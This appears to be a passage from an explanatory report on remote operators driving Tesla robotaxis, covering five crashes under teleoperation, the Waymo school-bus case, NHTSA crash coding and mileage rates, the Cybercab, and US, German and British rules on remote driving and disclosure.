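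Tesla's operators would get little practice from their ordinary work if remote driving is as rare as Steakley said. If each takeover covered 400 feet, the upper estimate for the barricade crash, an operator would need more than 1,600 takeovers to reach 200 km. Tesla would therefore have to provide nearly all of that practice in training.

### Taking over a stopped car

An operator who connects to a stopped car has not seen the road leading up to it. The operator may not know why the car stopped, which lane is closed for construction, or whether a cyclist has just pulled up alongside.

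*Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop* (Reisinger, 2025) describes a study in which 47 people in a driving simulator took over cars in city traffic after being given different amounts of time to watch the situation develop. Extra time helped most in complex situations. Adding information from the car's sensors to the video also helped.

Both Austin cars were stopped when the operators took over, so the operators should have had time to look around before driving, unless they felt pressure to clear the road. How long they looked isn't public. A replay of the half-minute before the car stopped would be a simple way to show an operator what they had missed, but Tesla hasn't said whether its operators get one.

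The safety monitors could have supplied some of the missing information, because they had seen the approach and could look out of every window. In its narratives, Tesla says only that the monitors requested help, not whether they described the scene to the operators or warned them about the fence and the barricade.

### When the advice is wrong

Letting the ADS drive avoids many of these problems, but the ADS can still act on a remote operator's mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes such a case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

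On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody aboard approached from the other direction and stopped, as Texas law requires. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The car set off again and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out.

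The Waymo car had correctly stopped, but the agent's answer led it to pass the bus illegally. Five other vehicles also did so, and nobody was hurt. Shi and colleagues describe this weakness, in which an assistant's input overrides something the ADS would otherwise treat as a reason to stop.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, which makes a missing US license less likely, since the Waymo staff without US licenses work overseas. The NTSB didn't report the delay or what the agent could see, and it hadn't determined the cause at the time of its preliminary report.

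If the car had already detected flashing lights or an extended stop arm, its software could have required a second agent to check the first agent's answer before the car moved. That would have taken a few seconds and might have caught the mistake. Waymo had told regulators in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after earlier incidents with school buses.

### Ways to prevent a crash

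The most direct safeguard for remote driving is to keep the car's collision checks active. In what Hans and Walter describe as shared control, the operator drives, but the car checks each command and overrides any that would cause a collision, for example by applying the emergency brakes.

A car may need rescuing because its software has detected an obstacle that isn't there, and if the same software can override the operator, the car stays stuck. One compromise would let the operator dismiss a warning but then limit the car to walking pace. At 2 mph, even with a 0.3-second delay, the car in the earlier calculation would stop in about 1.3 meters.

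A car could also restrict where the operator can steer. The operator might choose a path on the screen, or approve one that the car proposes, as in the case Shi and colleagues describe. The car would reject steering commands that took it too far from that path. This would have prevented the fence crash if the car had treated the curb as a boundary for the path. It wouldn't help if the path ran through a barricade that the car hadn't detected.

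If the operator only needs to supply the path, remote assistance may be enough. Hans and Walter argue that remote driving is still better for construction sites, where lane markings and signs change unpredictably and a human can quickly work out what to do, but they acknowledge that it needs a faster and more reliable connection. The January crash happened in the kind of place where they consider remote driving most useful. One crash doesn't refute their argument, but an operator who can't tell how close the car is to the barricade gains little from understanding the site.

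A car also needs a plan for a connection that gets worse during the drive. Vay's system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition if the delay exceeds a set limit. Tesla hasn't described such a plan. A car could also automatically lower its speed limit as the delay increases.

The remaining option is to leave the car where it is and send someone to drive it. This avoids the problems of remote driving, but the car can block the road in the meantime. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which stopped self-driving cars obstructed traffic or emergency crews. In one, a car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance crew until first responders moved it by hand. Around ten robotaxis also stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, blocking its narrow streets.

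A company therefore has to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of driving remotely at each stop, because a car at the side of a quiet street can usually wait but one in front of an ambulance needs to move immediately.

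## May to December 2026: more crashes under remote control

### The tree stump in Houston

In May 2026, a Tesla robotaxi stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. According to the narrative quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, the Model Y went onto a grassy slope while a remote operator was helping it leave. The operator kept trying to recover the car, and it hit "a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. Tesla reported property damage only.

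The Houston crash, which became public in July, was the first for which Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" as the driver type. NHTSA's form has a separate option for a remote person together with someone in the car, and Tesla didn't choose it, so probably no safety monitor was aboard. In both Austin crashes, a monitor had noticed the problem and called for help. In Houston, the request presumably came from the ADS. If so, the ADS detected that it couldn't continue, as a driverless car must, and the damage happened afterward, under remote control.

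Tesla's wording leaves some doubt about who was driving in the Houston crash. In the Austin narratives, the teleoperator "took over vehicle control." In Houston, the ADS "was being supported remotely," which could also describe an operator who sent it a path or nudged it forward. The driver code doesn't resolve this, because NHTSA applies "Remote" both to people who advise a car and to people who drive one. But Tesla also wrote that the operator "made contact with" the stump, which suggests the operator was driving. Electrek counts the crash as remote driving and is probably right. If the ADS was still driving, neither it nor the operator avoided the stump.

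A driver in the car might also have missed a stump hidden in grass, but could have gotten out to look before leaving the pavement.

### A parked SUV and a dumpster

Tesla reported two more crashes under remote control in August, which Lambert (2026) described in October in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*. In Dallas, a Model Y had stopped on a residential street with a concrete mixer truck on its right and a parked SUV on its left. An operator "remotely took control," moved the car forward and touched the SUV at 0.40 mph. In Austin, an operator "was in control" of a Model Y going straight between a utility pole and a dumpster in an alley when it hit the dumpster at about 1 mph. Neither car had passengers, and Tesla reported only property damage.

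| Crash | Speed | What the car hit | Tesla's driver code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | 8 mph | Metal fence | Not marked as remote |
| Austin, January 2026 | About 9 mph | Construction barricade | None |
| Houston, May 2026 | 2 mph | Tree stump | Remote |
| Dallas, August 2026 | 0.40 mph | Parked SUV | Remote |
| Austin, August 2026 | About 1 mph | Dumpster | Remote |

The three later crashes were much slower than the first two. At 2 mph, a car has about a twentieth of the kinetic energy it has at 9 mph. Tesla hasn't explained the lower speeds. It may have told its operators to slow down after the barricade crash, or these operators may have been driving slowly because the spaces were tight.

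The Dallas crash more likely happened because the operator couldn't see the side of the car well or misjudged the distance than because of video delay. At 0.40 mph a car covers about 18 cm per second, so it would have moved only about 5 cm during a delay of 0.3 seconds. That could matter if the gap was only a few centimeters wide, but an operator who knew the gap was that narrow would have had good reason not to move.

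The ADS made similar mistakes in January 2026, when it clipped a parked tow truck and backed into a pole. A human who takes over in a tight space may therefore not help much if they have to judge the gap from the same cameras. A person standing beside the car would see the gap better.

Waiting might also have worked in Dallas, since the concrete mixer would eventually have left. Tesla gave no reason in its narrative for moving the car sooner. It also didn't explain in the Austin narrative why an operator was driving at all.

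### How Tesla coded the five crashes

In November, Motorhead, a newsletter by the Tesla critic Brad Munchen, also counted five crashes during remote driving. It found that Tesla hadn't marked a remote operator in the driver field for two of them and had listed the ADS as "verified engaged" in all five.

Other sources support most of this. Lambert identified the same five crashes and the same three with the remote code. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, which copies entries from the federal data, lists the barricade crash as "Verified Engaged." Tesla's original report on the fence crash also listed the ADS as engaged. Electrek includes the Houston crash among Tesla's ADS reports, which is consistent with Motorhead's description but doesn't confirm the word "verified."

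Three of the five crashes under remote control are marked "Remote" in the driver field, all of them since May 2026. The other two can be identified only from the narratives. The first of the five happened within weeks of the service's launch, so a search of the driver field alone would wrongly suggest that Tesla's operators started crashing cars only after the company began removing safety monitors.

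The same search could also pick up crashes at other companies in which an operator only gave advice.

NHTSA now sorts crashes in its public charts by the type of automation reported as engaged, and Wiacek selected crashes for his analysis by whether the ADS was engaged in the 30 seconds before impact. Because of the engagement code, either method would count all five of these crashes as ADS crashes, though a human was apparently driving each time.

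Leaving out the five crashes would also be misleading, because Tesla could then improve its software's apparent record by handing difficult situations to operators, whose crashes would disappear from the total. It makes sense to separate the five when judging the ADS, but they should stay in the total when judging the service, since pedestrians are no safer when the person who misjudges a gap is a remote operator.

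"Verified engaged" would be accurate if the ADS was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before each crash. In the Houston crash, the operator was helping the car out of a dead end, the car went onto a slope, and the operator then continued the recovery. This could have happened in under 30 seconds, but that seems quick for a car moving at around 2 mph, which covers only about 90 feet in that time. That makes it more likely that Tesla counts the ADS as engaged even while an operator drives.

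Companies can also report the ADS as "Verified Not Engaged." Platform Aeronaut's copy includes a January 2026 Waymo crash with that status, at 5 mph in Tempe, Arizona.

### Driverless expansion and the crash total

Tesla began removing safety monitors from its cars on January 22, 2026, and extended the service to Dallas and Houston in April. The service was still tiny when the Houston crash happened. Electrek cites an independent count by Robotaxi Tracker, which in June listed about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston.

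Mileage grew faster over the summer. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that Tesla had reached that total by early September, a sharp increase in six weeks. Motorhead puts the figure at nearly 2 million miles through the end of September. In October, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week, although Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles per week nationally.

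Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026. Nineteen happened with a monitor aboard and 24 without one:

| Month in 2026 | Driverless crashes |
|---|---|
| May | 3 |
| June | 3 |
| July | 3 |
| August | 9 |
| September | 6 |

The total is plausible because subtracting September's six crashes leaves 37 through August, close to the 36 reports Lambert found in the data that first included the August crashes. One late report would explain the difference. As of early December, NHTSA hadn't published its next monthly release, so the public total didn't include most crashes from October onward.

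Some of the driverless crashes resemble the earlier ones. In May, a Tesla turned into a parking lot entrance in Dallas at 5 mph and hit a thin metal chain, much as another had done in Austin the previous September. In two other crashes, both in Austin, a construction truck and an SUV each reversed into a Tesla.

Twenty-four crashes in nearly 2 million miles is about one per 80,000 miles. The mileage figures for September don't support Motorhead's argument that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than mileage. If the cars had driven about 1 million miles by the end of August, their 18 crashes to that point amount to about one per 56,000 miles. In September they would have driven almost another million miles and had six crashes, or about one per 160,000. That improvement may not be real, though, because the two mileage totals may not count the same thing, and an increase from 1 million to nearly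 2 million in a month is suspiciously steep.

A remote operator was driving in three of the 24 crashes since May (13%), assuming that all three cars were driverless, and in two of the 19 with a monitor aboard (11%). Removing the monitors didn't noticeably change the proportion, but with numbers this small, a large change could easily go unnoticed.

None of the three later crashes under remote control injured anyone. Motorhead lists an injury in a driverless car in September, but that crash appears not to have happened under remote control. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car carrying two riders that drove over a pothole near a work zone in Dallas at 29 mph. One rider later said they had sought medical care. Tesla named only the ADS in that narrative, and 29 mph is far above the company's 10 mph limit for remote operators.

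### Recovering a stuck Cybercab

All five cars that crashed under remote control were Model Ys. They have a steering wheel and pedals, so if remote help fails, a Tesla employee or a police officer can get in and drive.

That changed with the Cybercab, a two-seat car that Tesla designed as a robotaxi. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. The cars have no "permanently attached" steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator pedal or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened an inquiry into whether the Cybercab complies with federal safety standards.

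Suppose a Cybercab stops between a mixer truck and a parked SUV, as the Model Y did in Dallas. If the ADS can't find a way out, an operator can advise it or send it a new path. If that fails, the operator can try to drive it remotely. If that fails too, Tesla could send someone to drive a Model Y, but that person would need a portable control to drive a Cybercab. The phrase "permanently attached" doesn't rule out such a control, but Tesla hasn't publicly described one. Without it, the remaining choices are to wait, push the car or tow it.

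Riders and first responders can't drive a Cybercab either, so first responders may have to ask Tesla to move it. In a Model Y, a rider could at least move to the driver's seat in an emergency, if Tesla's software allowed it. Motorhead includes a video of an Austin police officer talking to a Cybercab teleoperator, so Tesla does have remote staff for these cars, but it isn't clear from the video's title whether the operator drove the car.

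Remote driving is therefore more valuable for a Cybercab than for a Model Y, because there are fewer other ways to move the car. Its failures are also harder to fix. An employee can back a Model Y down if a remote operator gets it stuck on a slope, but a Cybercab that loses its connection while blocking a lane may stay there until a tow truck arrives. These differences give Tesla a reason to keep using remote driving despite the five crashes, and a strong reason to make it safer.

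The Cybercab's own crashes don't yet show how this works in practice. Of the eight in NHTSA's November data, four involved driverless cars in Austin, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The other four involved cars with steering wheels and pedals, supervised by a human. The incidents Loynds lists include a pothole hit at 5 mph, a rear-end collision, and a car that crossed a sidewalk and drove off the curb at 3 mph.

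AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the same data, reports that all four driverless crashes happened below about 5 mph and mentions no injuries in them. Loynds mentions a minor injury that required hospital treatment after a 5 mph crash in Austin. That crash probably involved the supervised car there. Neither account attributes a Cybercab crash to a remote operator. Tesla withheld the narratives for the four supervised cars, as it had in its robotaxi reports until 2026.

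The car that drove off the curb is the most relevant of these cases to remote recovery, because if it couldn't continue afterward, someone had to get it back onto the road without a steering wheel.

### What five crashes can show about reliance

Lambert wrote that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision. That would be true of almost any remote driving program, because the federal data leave out takeovers that end safely. Electrek acknowledged in July that nobody could calculate a rate from the reports, but it also described the Houston crash as a story about "how often these cars need a human to bail them out," which nobody can tell from a single crash.

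The missing number is how many times operators drove. To see how much it matters, take the three crashes since May and assume that they came from 2 million driverless miles. Then compare two guesses about how often an operator had to drive:

| | One session per 200 miles | One session per 20,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving sessions | 10,000 | 100 |
| Crashes | 3 | 3 |
| Crashes per session | 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 33 |
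| 95% range from chance alone | 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 160 to 1 in 12 |

Both guesses are invented, and the truth could lie outside them. The resulting risks differ by a factor of 100, and even the ranges that allow for chance don't overlap.

They also describe two very different services. In the first, a car that drives 100 miles a day would need a remote operator to drive it once every two days. Tesla would depend heavily on remote driving, but its operators would seldom hit anything. In the second, the same car would need an operator less than twice a year, who would crash in about 3% of those drives.

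Steakley told Markey that operators drive only in "rare cases," which suggests that the ADS seldom needs them to. With three crashes under remote control, the rarer those cases are, the higher the operators' crash rate is. Tesla therefore can't use the same crashes to claim both that it hardly ever needs remote driving and that remote driving is very safe.

Even the first scenario implies a high crash rate. If each session covered 400 feet, the upper estimate for the barricade crash, 10,000 sessions would total about 760 miles, or one crash every 250 miles. About once every 4,400 miles, Vay's trainees in Las Vegas made a mistake that had a significant chance of damaging the car. They were driving on ordinary streets, while Tesla's operators were working around dumpsters and mixer trucks, so the comparison exaggerates any difference in skill. But it suggests that rescues are dangerous however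 good the operators are.

In all five crashes under remote control, the Tesla hit something stationary. About half of the crashes under the ADS in the first 17 reports involved another road user or an animal running into the car or its path. If operators spent many hours driving in traffic, other drivers would probably have run into them at some point too. The reports through September include no such crash, which fits with short sessions in quiet places. This is weak evidence against the idea that operators secretly do much of the driving, but it doesn't rule out thousands of brief rescues.

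Tesla's three Houston cars had been there for only about a month when a remote operator crashed one. Rescues may have been fairly common, each rescue may have carried a high risk, or Tesla may have been unlucky. Here too, telling which explanation is right requires the number of remote-control sessions.

### The comparison with Waymo and Zoox

Five of 43 Tesla crash reports described a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. Motorhead found no such description in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021.

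Much of the contrast follows from the companies' rules. Waymo and Zoox don't let their staff drive cars remotely, apart from Waymo's unused 2 mph tool, so there is no remote driving during which a crash could happen. The comparison shows that they have avoided this particular risk, but not how often their cars get stuck or whether their way of rescuing them is safer overall.

Those companies have other risks instead, such as the bad advice in the school bus case and stopped cars that block the road. An employee sent to drive a stopped car could also hit something. If the ADS has been off for more than 30 seconds by then, the Standing General Order doesn't require the company to report the crash. Crashes during Tesla's remote rescues are therefore more likely to appear in the federal data than crashes during rescues by an employee on the spot.

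The comparison is stronger on whether a robotaxi service needs remote driving. In October, Waymo was driving seven times as many miles per week as Tesla without remote driving. Tesla may have good reasons to want it, especially for a car with no steering wheel, but Waymo's experience makes it hard to argue that a large service needs it. Motorhead draws a narrower conclusion, that Tesla's cars need remote drivers in some situations where the software fails. The narratives support that as a description of how Tesla runs its service, though in Dallas the car might only have needed to wait for the mixer truck to leave.

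## How lawmakers and regulators have responded

By December 2026, no US agency had publicly penalized Tesla for a crash under remote control or announced an investigation into its remote driving. Members of Congress had asked for an investigation and introduced bills that would reveal more about how often robotaxis need help. State rules vary widely. All five crashes under remote control happened in Texas, where the law focuses on the driving software and has almost no rules specific to remote operators.

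### Letters from Congress

NHTSA asked Tesla about its robotaxi plans before the launch and contacted the company again within days of it. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025) describes videos of one car apparently using the wrong lane and another speeding. Tesla marked its answers to a request for information as confidential business information, according to CBT News' *Tesla faces safety questions after Austin robotaxi rollout*. The public therefore wouldn't know if NHTSA later asked about the July fence crash in the same correspondence.

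In February 2026, Peña's testimony about Waymo's staff in the Philippines prompted the Office of Rep. Buddy Carter (2026) to ask the Transportation Department to investigate remote operators based abroad. Tesla's operators all work in the United States, so the request didn't concern them.

Markey made a broader request in a letter published on March 31, asking NHTSA to investigate the remote operations of every self-driving company on US roads (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He wrote that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He also wrote that they "generally do not teleoperate the vehicle," although Tesla had told him five days earlier that its operators could. The letter is therefore mostly about advice from remote operators, and a regulator could have done much of what he asked without examining remote driving.

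The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published a second letter on June 16, a month after the two Austin crashes became public. In it, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut criticized the statistics Tesla uses to promote Full Self-Driving in customers' cars. They didn't mention the crashes, but two of their complaints also matter for robotaxis.

Tesla counts a crash against Full Self-Driving only if the software was active at the time of the crash or in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA uses a 30-second window. If Tesla applied its own rule to robotaxis and treated the automated driving system as off during remote driving, its figures would exclude a crash six seconds after a remote operator took over.

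The senators also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla withhold crash details when the agency's chief counsel can reject confidentiality claims. Tesla had by then released its robotaxi narratives, but the question still applied to its customers' cars. The senators wanted answers by July 6, and no reply from NHTSA has become public.

### What NHTSA is investigating

NHTSA opened two actions on Tesla's robotaxis in the fall of 2026, and neither is about remote driving.

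NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's safety certification on September 3, the day the car entered service. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA is asking for the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification. In particular, it is asking how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some federal standards don't apply to a car without ordinary controls. The audit could indirectly affect remote driving, because if Tesla had to fit a steering wheel and pedals, an employee could once again get in and move a stranded car.

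The second began with a petition from a member of the public. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records an allegation, supported by links to three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis speed through school zones with the ADS engaged. NHTSA opened its review on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition. Opening such a review doesn't mean the agency has found a defect.

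None of the ten investigations NHTSA opened between October 23 and November 19 concerns Tesla or remote driving. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an earlier inquiry into Actually Smart Summon, which lets a Tesla owner move a car around a parking lot with a phone app. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026) calls this a "remote driving function," but it has no connection to the robotaxi operators.

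The open case most likely to involve a remote operator is about Waymo. On November 6, NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo's 2025 software recall had stopped its cars from passing school buses. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete, and it intends to find out what caused them. The January 2026 case in Austin, in which a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals, also happened after the update. A thorough review would have to separate software errors from wrong answers by staff, which would set a useful precedent for Tesla's crashes.

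### The AV Safety Data Act

Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act on January 29, 2026, a few days before he wrote to the companies. Representative Kevin Mullin of California had proposed a House version in July 2025. Both would put NHTSA's crash reporting into law and add the mileage figures it lacks.

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AV Safety Data Act* (2026) would require a monthly report from each company covering three things:

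- miles driven on public roads, broken down by model, major software version, county, type of road and whether anyone was in the car
- collisions that injured a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone in another vehicle
- every "unplanned stoppage event"

The third item comes closest to providing the missing number of remote drives. A stoppage counts if the car stops in a travel lane and can't continue without retrieval, manual intervention or "the assistance of a remote operator." It also counts if the car gets in the way of first responders, public transit or a work zone. For each stoppage, the company would have to describe any intervention and report how many seconds passed before it intervened.

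The Dallas crash of August 2026 shows how this would work. The Model Y had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. Assuming it was in a travel lane and couldn't continue by itself, Tesla would have had to report the stop even if the operator had then driven the car out without touching anything. With a year of such reports, anyone could compare the rescues that ended in a crash with those that didn't.

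The count would still have gaps. The car in the July 2025 fence crash had stopped at the side of the street, which may not be a travel lane, so that stop might not be counted. Requests for advice made while a car is still moving wouldn't count either. The bill covers "information about any intervention" but doesn't require the company to specify whether an operator advised the car or drove it. NHTSA could fix that by requiring one extra field in the detailed regulations.

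The bill might also end the redactions, because it would require NHTSA to publish everything companies submit under it, including the crash reports, and makes no exception for confidential business information. Tesla would presumably dispute that reading.

As of June 2026, LegiList's *AV Safety Data Act* showed no action on the Senate bill after its referral to the Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsor would then have to reintroduce it.

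### Wider bills on self-driving vehicles

The main House bill on self-driving cars, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set federal safety standards and let companies build cars without steering wheels. It would also override state laws on self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel approved it 12 to 11 on February 10. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted no, and that the disputes were over state powers and safety data. The override matters for remote driving because all existing rules on remote operators are state rules. Whether they survived would depend on whether Congress treated them as rules about vehicles or about drivers, whom states have traditionally licensed.

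Lawmakers have gone further on trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a transportation bill that had cleared only a House committee, by 62 votes to 2 in May, despite the title. The bill would require remote drivers of self-driving trucks and buses to be in the United States and licensed for the vehicle. Time spent monitoring a truck would count as driving time under the federal limits on drivers' hours. A rulemaking committee would also consider how many vehicles one person may be responsible for.

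None of that would cover a Model Y taxi, which is too small to be a commercial motor vehicle under federal trucking rules. If the bill became law in that form, a person remotely driving an empty truck would have to meet federal standards that would not apply to someone remotely driving a robotaxi with passengers. The bill would also have the Transportation Department study whether NHTSA's current crash reporting is adequate, which could help robotaxi passengers too.

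### State rules in Texas, California and Florida

| | Texas | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is driving under remote control | The ADS if it counts as engaged, otherwise probably the remote operator | The remote driver | The ADS if engaged; the law separately allows a human to operate the car remotely |
| License | No specific rule for remote operators | Valid license held for three years, with limits on violations | License from a US jurisdiction |
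| Location | No rule | Not among the listed qualifications | Must be in the United States |
| Regular reports to the state | A list of vehicles and signed statements | Mileage, collisions, system failures, immobilized cars and hard braking | None in the main statute on self-driving cars |

The Texas Legislature passed the state's current law, *S.B. No. 2807*, in 2025. Under it, an engaged automated driving system (ADS) is the operator of the car, and any traffic ticket goes to the company that holds the state's authorization. The law defines a "human driver" as a person "in an automated motor vehicle" who controls all or part of the driving, so the definition doesn't cover someone controlling the car from a desk in Palo Alto.

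Before the rules were final, the city of Austin asked the state to clarify whether they covered cars driven by a teleoperator. In *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles replied that the statute already settled the matter, because a remote operator "does not fit within the statutory definition" of a human driver. That reply doesn't establish what a remote operator is, or what license and training the job requires.

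Austin also asked the state to clarify what data, if any, companies had to report to cities, such as collisions, fleet sizes and encounters with emergency crews. The city recommended that companies disclose which cars have no driver controls. Dallas wanted applicants to submit their crash history. The department refused all of these requests, saying they were beyond its powers, and the law bars cities from making their own rules. Companies must still give the state a plan for emergency crews that covers how to reach a support specialist and how to move the car off the road.

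Texas has required driverless companies to have an authorization since May 28, 2026. The Texas DMV must grant one if the paperwork is complete, and it can later suspend or restrict it if a car endangers the public. Under the law, this means the car's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* says the department is unlikely to act on anything less. All five crashes under remote control fall well short of that standard.

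California, by contrast, restricts who can be a remote driver. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs "part or all" of the driving in real time, much as J3016 does. A remote driver can have no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone in the previous three years, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten. The company must train and certify the driver for each type of task. A remote assistant needs only training and a valid license.

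California also requires companies seeking to run driverless cars to disclose much that Tesla didn't tell Markey. They must report the average and maximum delay between the car and a remote assistant, explain what happens if the connection fails, and provide photographs of the equipment operators use. Companies submit this information to the state's motor vehicle department, so the public may not see it. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* lists the broader data companies must report, including data on immobilized vehicles.

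California's testing rules apply to cars on the state's roads. A December 2025 draft from California DMV (2025) extended the requirements for remote staff to cars in commercial service. But California's standards don't appear to apply when Tesla staff in Palo Alto remotely drive a car in Austin, and Texas has no equivalent.

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) links the new standards partly to the Senate hearing at which Waymo disclosed its overseas staff. The section on remote assistants doesn't require them to be in the United States, so it does little to keep the work in the country, if that was the aim. It also requires companies to record which jurisdiction issued each assistant's license, which suggests that a foreign license may be acceptable.

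Florida has for years restricted where remote operators can work. They must be physically in the United States and hold a license from a US jurisdiction, according to a legislative analysis by the Florida Senate. Under Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), a car may run with nobody aboard while its teleoperation system is engaged. Florida therefore explicitly permits what Tesla does in Texas. Its two requirements for operators would not have prevented any of the crashes, since Tesla's operators already meet both.

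### The barricade crash under Texas law

By January 2026, the new Texas law was in effect, but nobody had to comply with its revised rules for another four months. The older wording made the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) the operator under traffic law while the system was engaged. The change in wording hardly matters for Tesla, because it both builds the system and runs the service.

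Who could be ticketed, and whether anyone needed a driver's license, depends on whether the ADS was engaged when the car hit the barricade. If it was, Tesla would receive any ticket, and nobody involved needed a license. If it wasn't, the special rules don't apply, and the ordinary traffic code defines the operator as whoever drives the vehicle or has actual physical control of it. That seems to describe the teleoperator, who would then need a license and could be ticketed personally.

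Tesla told NHTSA that the ADS was "Verified Engaged," but that doesn't settle whether the system was engaged under Texas law. The federal code covers any moment in the 30 seconds before a crash, and the Texas law has no such window. A Texas court would have to decide whether software can be engaged in performing "the entire dynamic driving task" while a person is steering. On a plain reading it can't, but a company has some reason to argue that it can, because that would keep its employees from being treated as drivers.

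A police officer at the scene would have struggled to work this out. The only person in the car was the safety monitor, who hadn't been driving. A Texas DMV handout for police describes the operator as the person or entity that "causes the Automated Driving System to engage." This definition may be meant only for the authorization rules, but an officer who relied on it could reach a different answer from the one in the statute.

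Liability for the damage is simpler, because the barricade's owner could claim against Tesla however the traffic question is resolved. If the teleoperator was careless, Tesla would generally be liable for its employee's negligence at work. If a camera failed or the car should have braked by itself, the owner could bring a product defect claim against Tesla as the manufacturer. Whether the operator or the car was at fault would matter much more if an outside contractor employed the operators, because the contractor and Tesla could then blame each other.

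The claimant would still have to know whether to blame the software or a person's driving. Until May 2026, the public federal data suggested that the ADS was driving, so someone with a damaged fence or barricade could have spent money trying to prove a software defect when they had a stronger case about a person's driving. Tesla would have had to hand over its records in a lawsuit, but few people sue over such minor damage.

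If the same crash happened now, Texas would probably do nothing. Nobody was seriously hurt or likely to be, so the authorization wouldn't be at risk. The car or someone acting for it would still have to follow the state's normal rules after a collision, and Tesla would have to file a federal report.

### Remote driving rules in Germany and Britain

A German regulation specifically for remote driving took effect in December 2025 as a five-year trial. The remote driver is legally the car's driver, the company needs official approval to operate, and the car must stop itself safely if the connection fails. German road traffic law also makes the vehicle's keeper liable for harm caused by its operation without proof of fault, so an injured person doesn't need to find out who or what was driving.

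Britain's proposals deal more directly with blame. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended requiring companies to get a license to drive cars remotely with nobody aboard. Remote drivers would face prosecution for bad driving like anyone else, but the company, not the driver, would answer for problems beyond the driver's control, such as a faulty connection. The Commission also recommended no-fault compensation for victims and a ban on driving cars in Britain from abroad.

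The Austin crashes show why that division is useful. The teleoperator in January would be at fault if they had a clear view of the barricade and drove into it, but Tesla would be at fault if the picture froze or the cameras didn't cover the left corner. Investigators would need the video and the connection logs to tell which happened, and Texas law doesn't require Tesla to give the state either one routinely.

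### Whether companies should have to disclose more

Companies' main arguments against publishing how often their cars need help are that the figures are trade secrets and that companies don't measure remote sessions in a standard way.

The second argument is a case for better definitions. Mullin's side makes this point in a release carried by Capitol Releases, arguing that consistent reporting would help the public compare manufacturers. Most of the definitions already exist. J3016 separates remote driving from remote assistance, California's rules make much the same distinction, and Markey's bill defines a stoppage. For Tesla, a workable measure would be how many times an operator directly moved a car, how far it was driven each time and whether it hit anything. Steakley told Markey that Tesla logs every remote action, so collecting this data should take little extra work.

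Definitions wouldn't make the figures fully comparable. A company that runs only on wide, quiet streets will need fewer rescues than one that goes down alleys, and a company under pressure to report a low number might leave cars stuck when it should help them. For years California published counts of "disengagements," moments when a test driver or the system itself ended automated driving, but the totals were a poor guide to safety because companies made different judgments about what to count. Mileage by type of road, which Markey's bill requires, would help account for differences in where companies drive, but it wouldn't address the pressure to leave cars stuck.

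Trade secrets are a more serious objection. A monthly count by software version would let a rival see whether each release needed less help than the last, which is roughly what Tesla feared in the *Washington Post* case. But this objection applies to publishing the figures, not to collecting them. NHTSA could require the full data in confidence, as it has already done with Tesla's answers to its questions, and publish only yearly totals without software versions.

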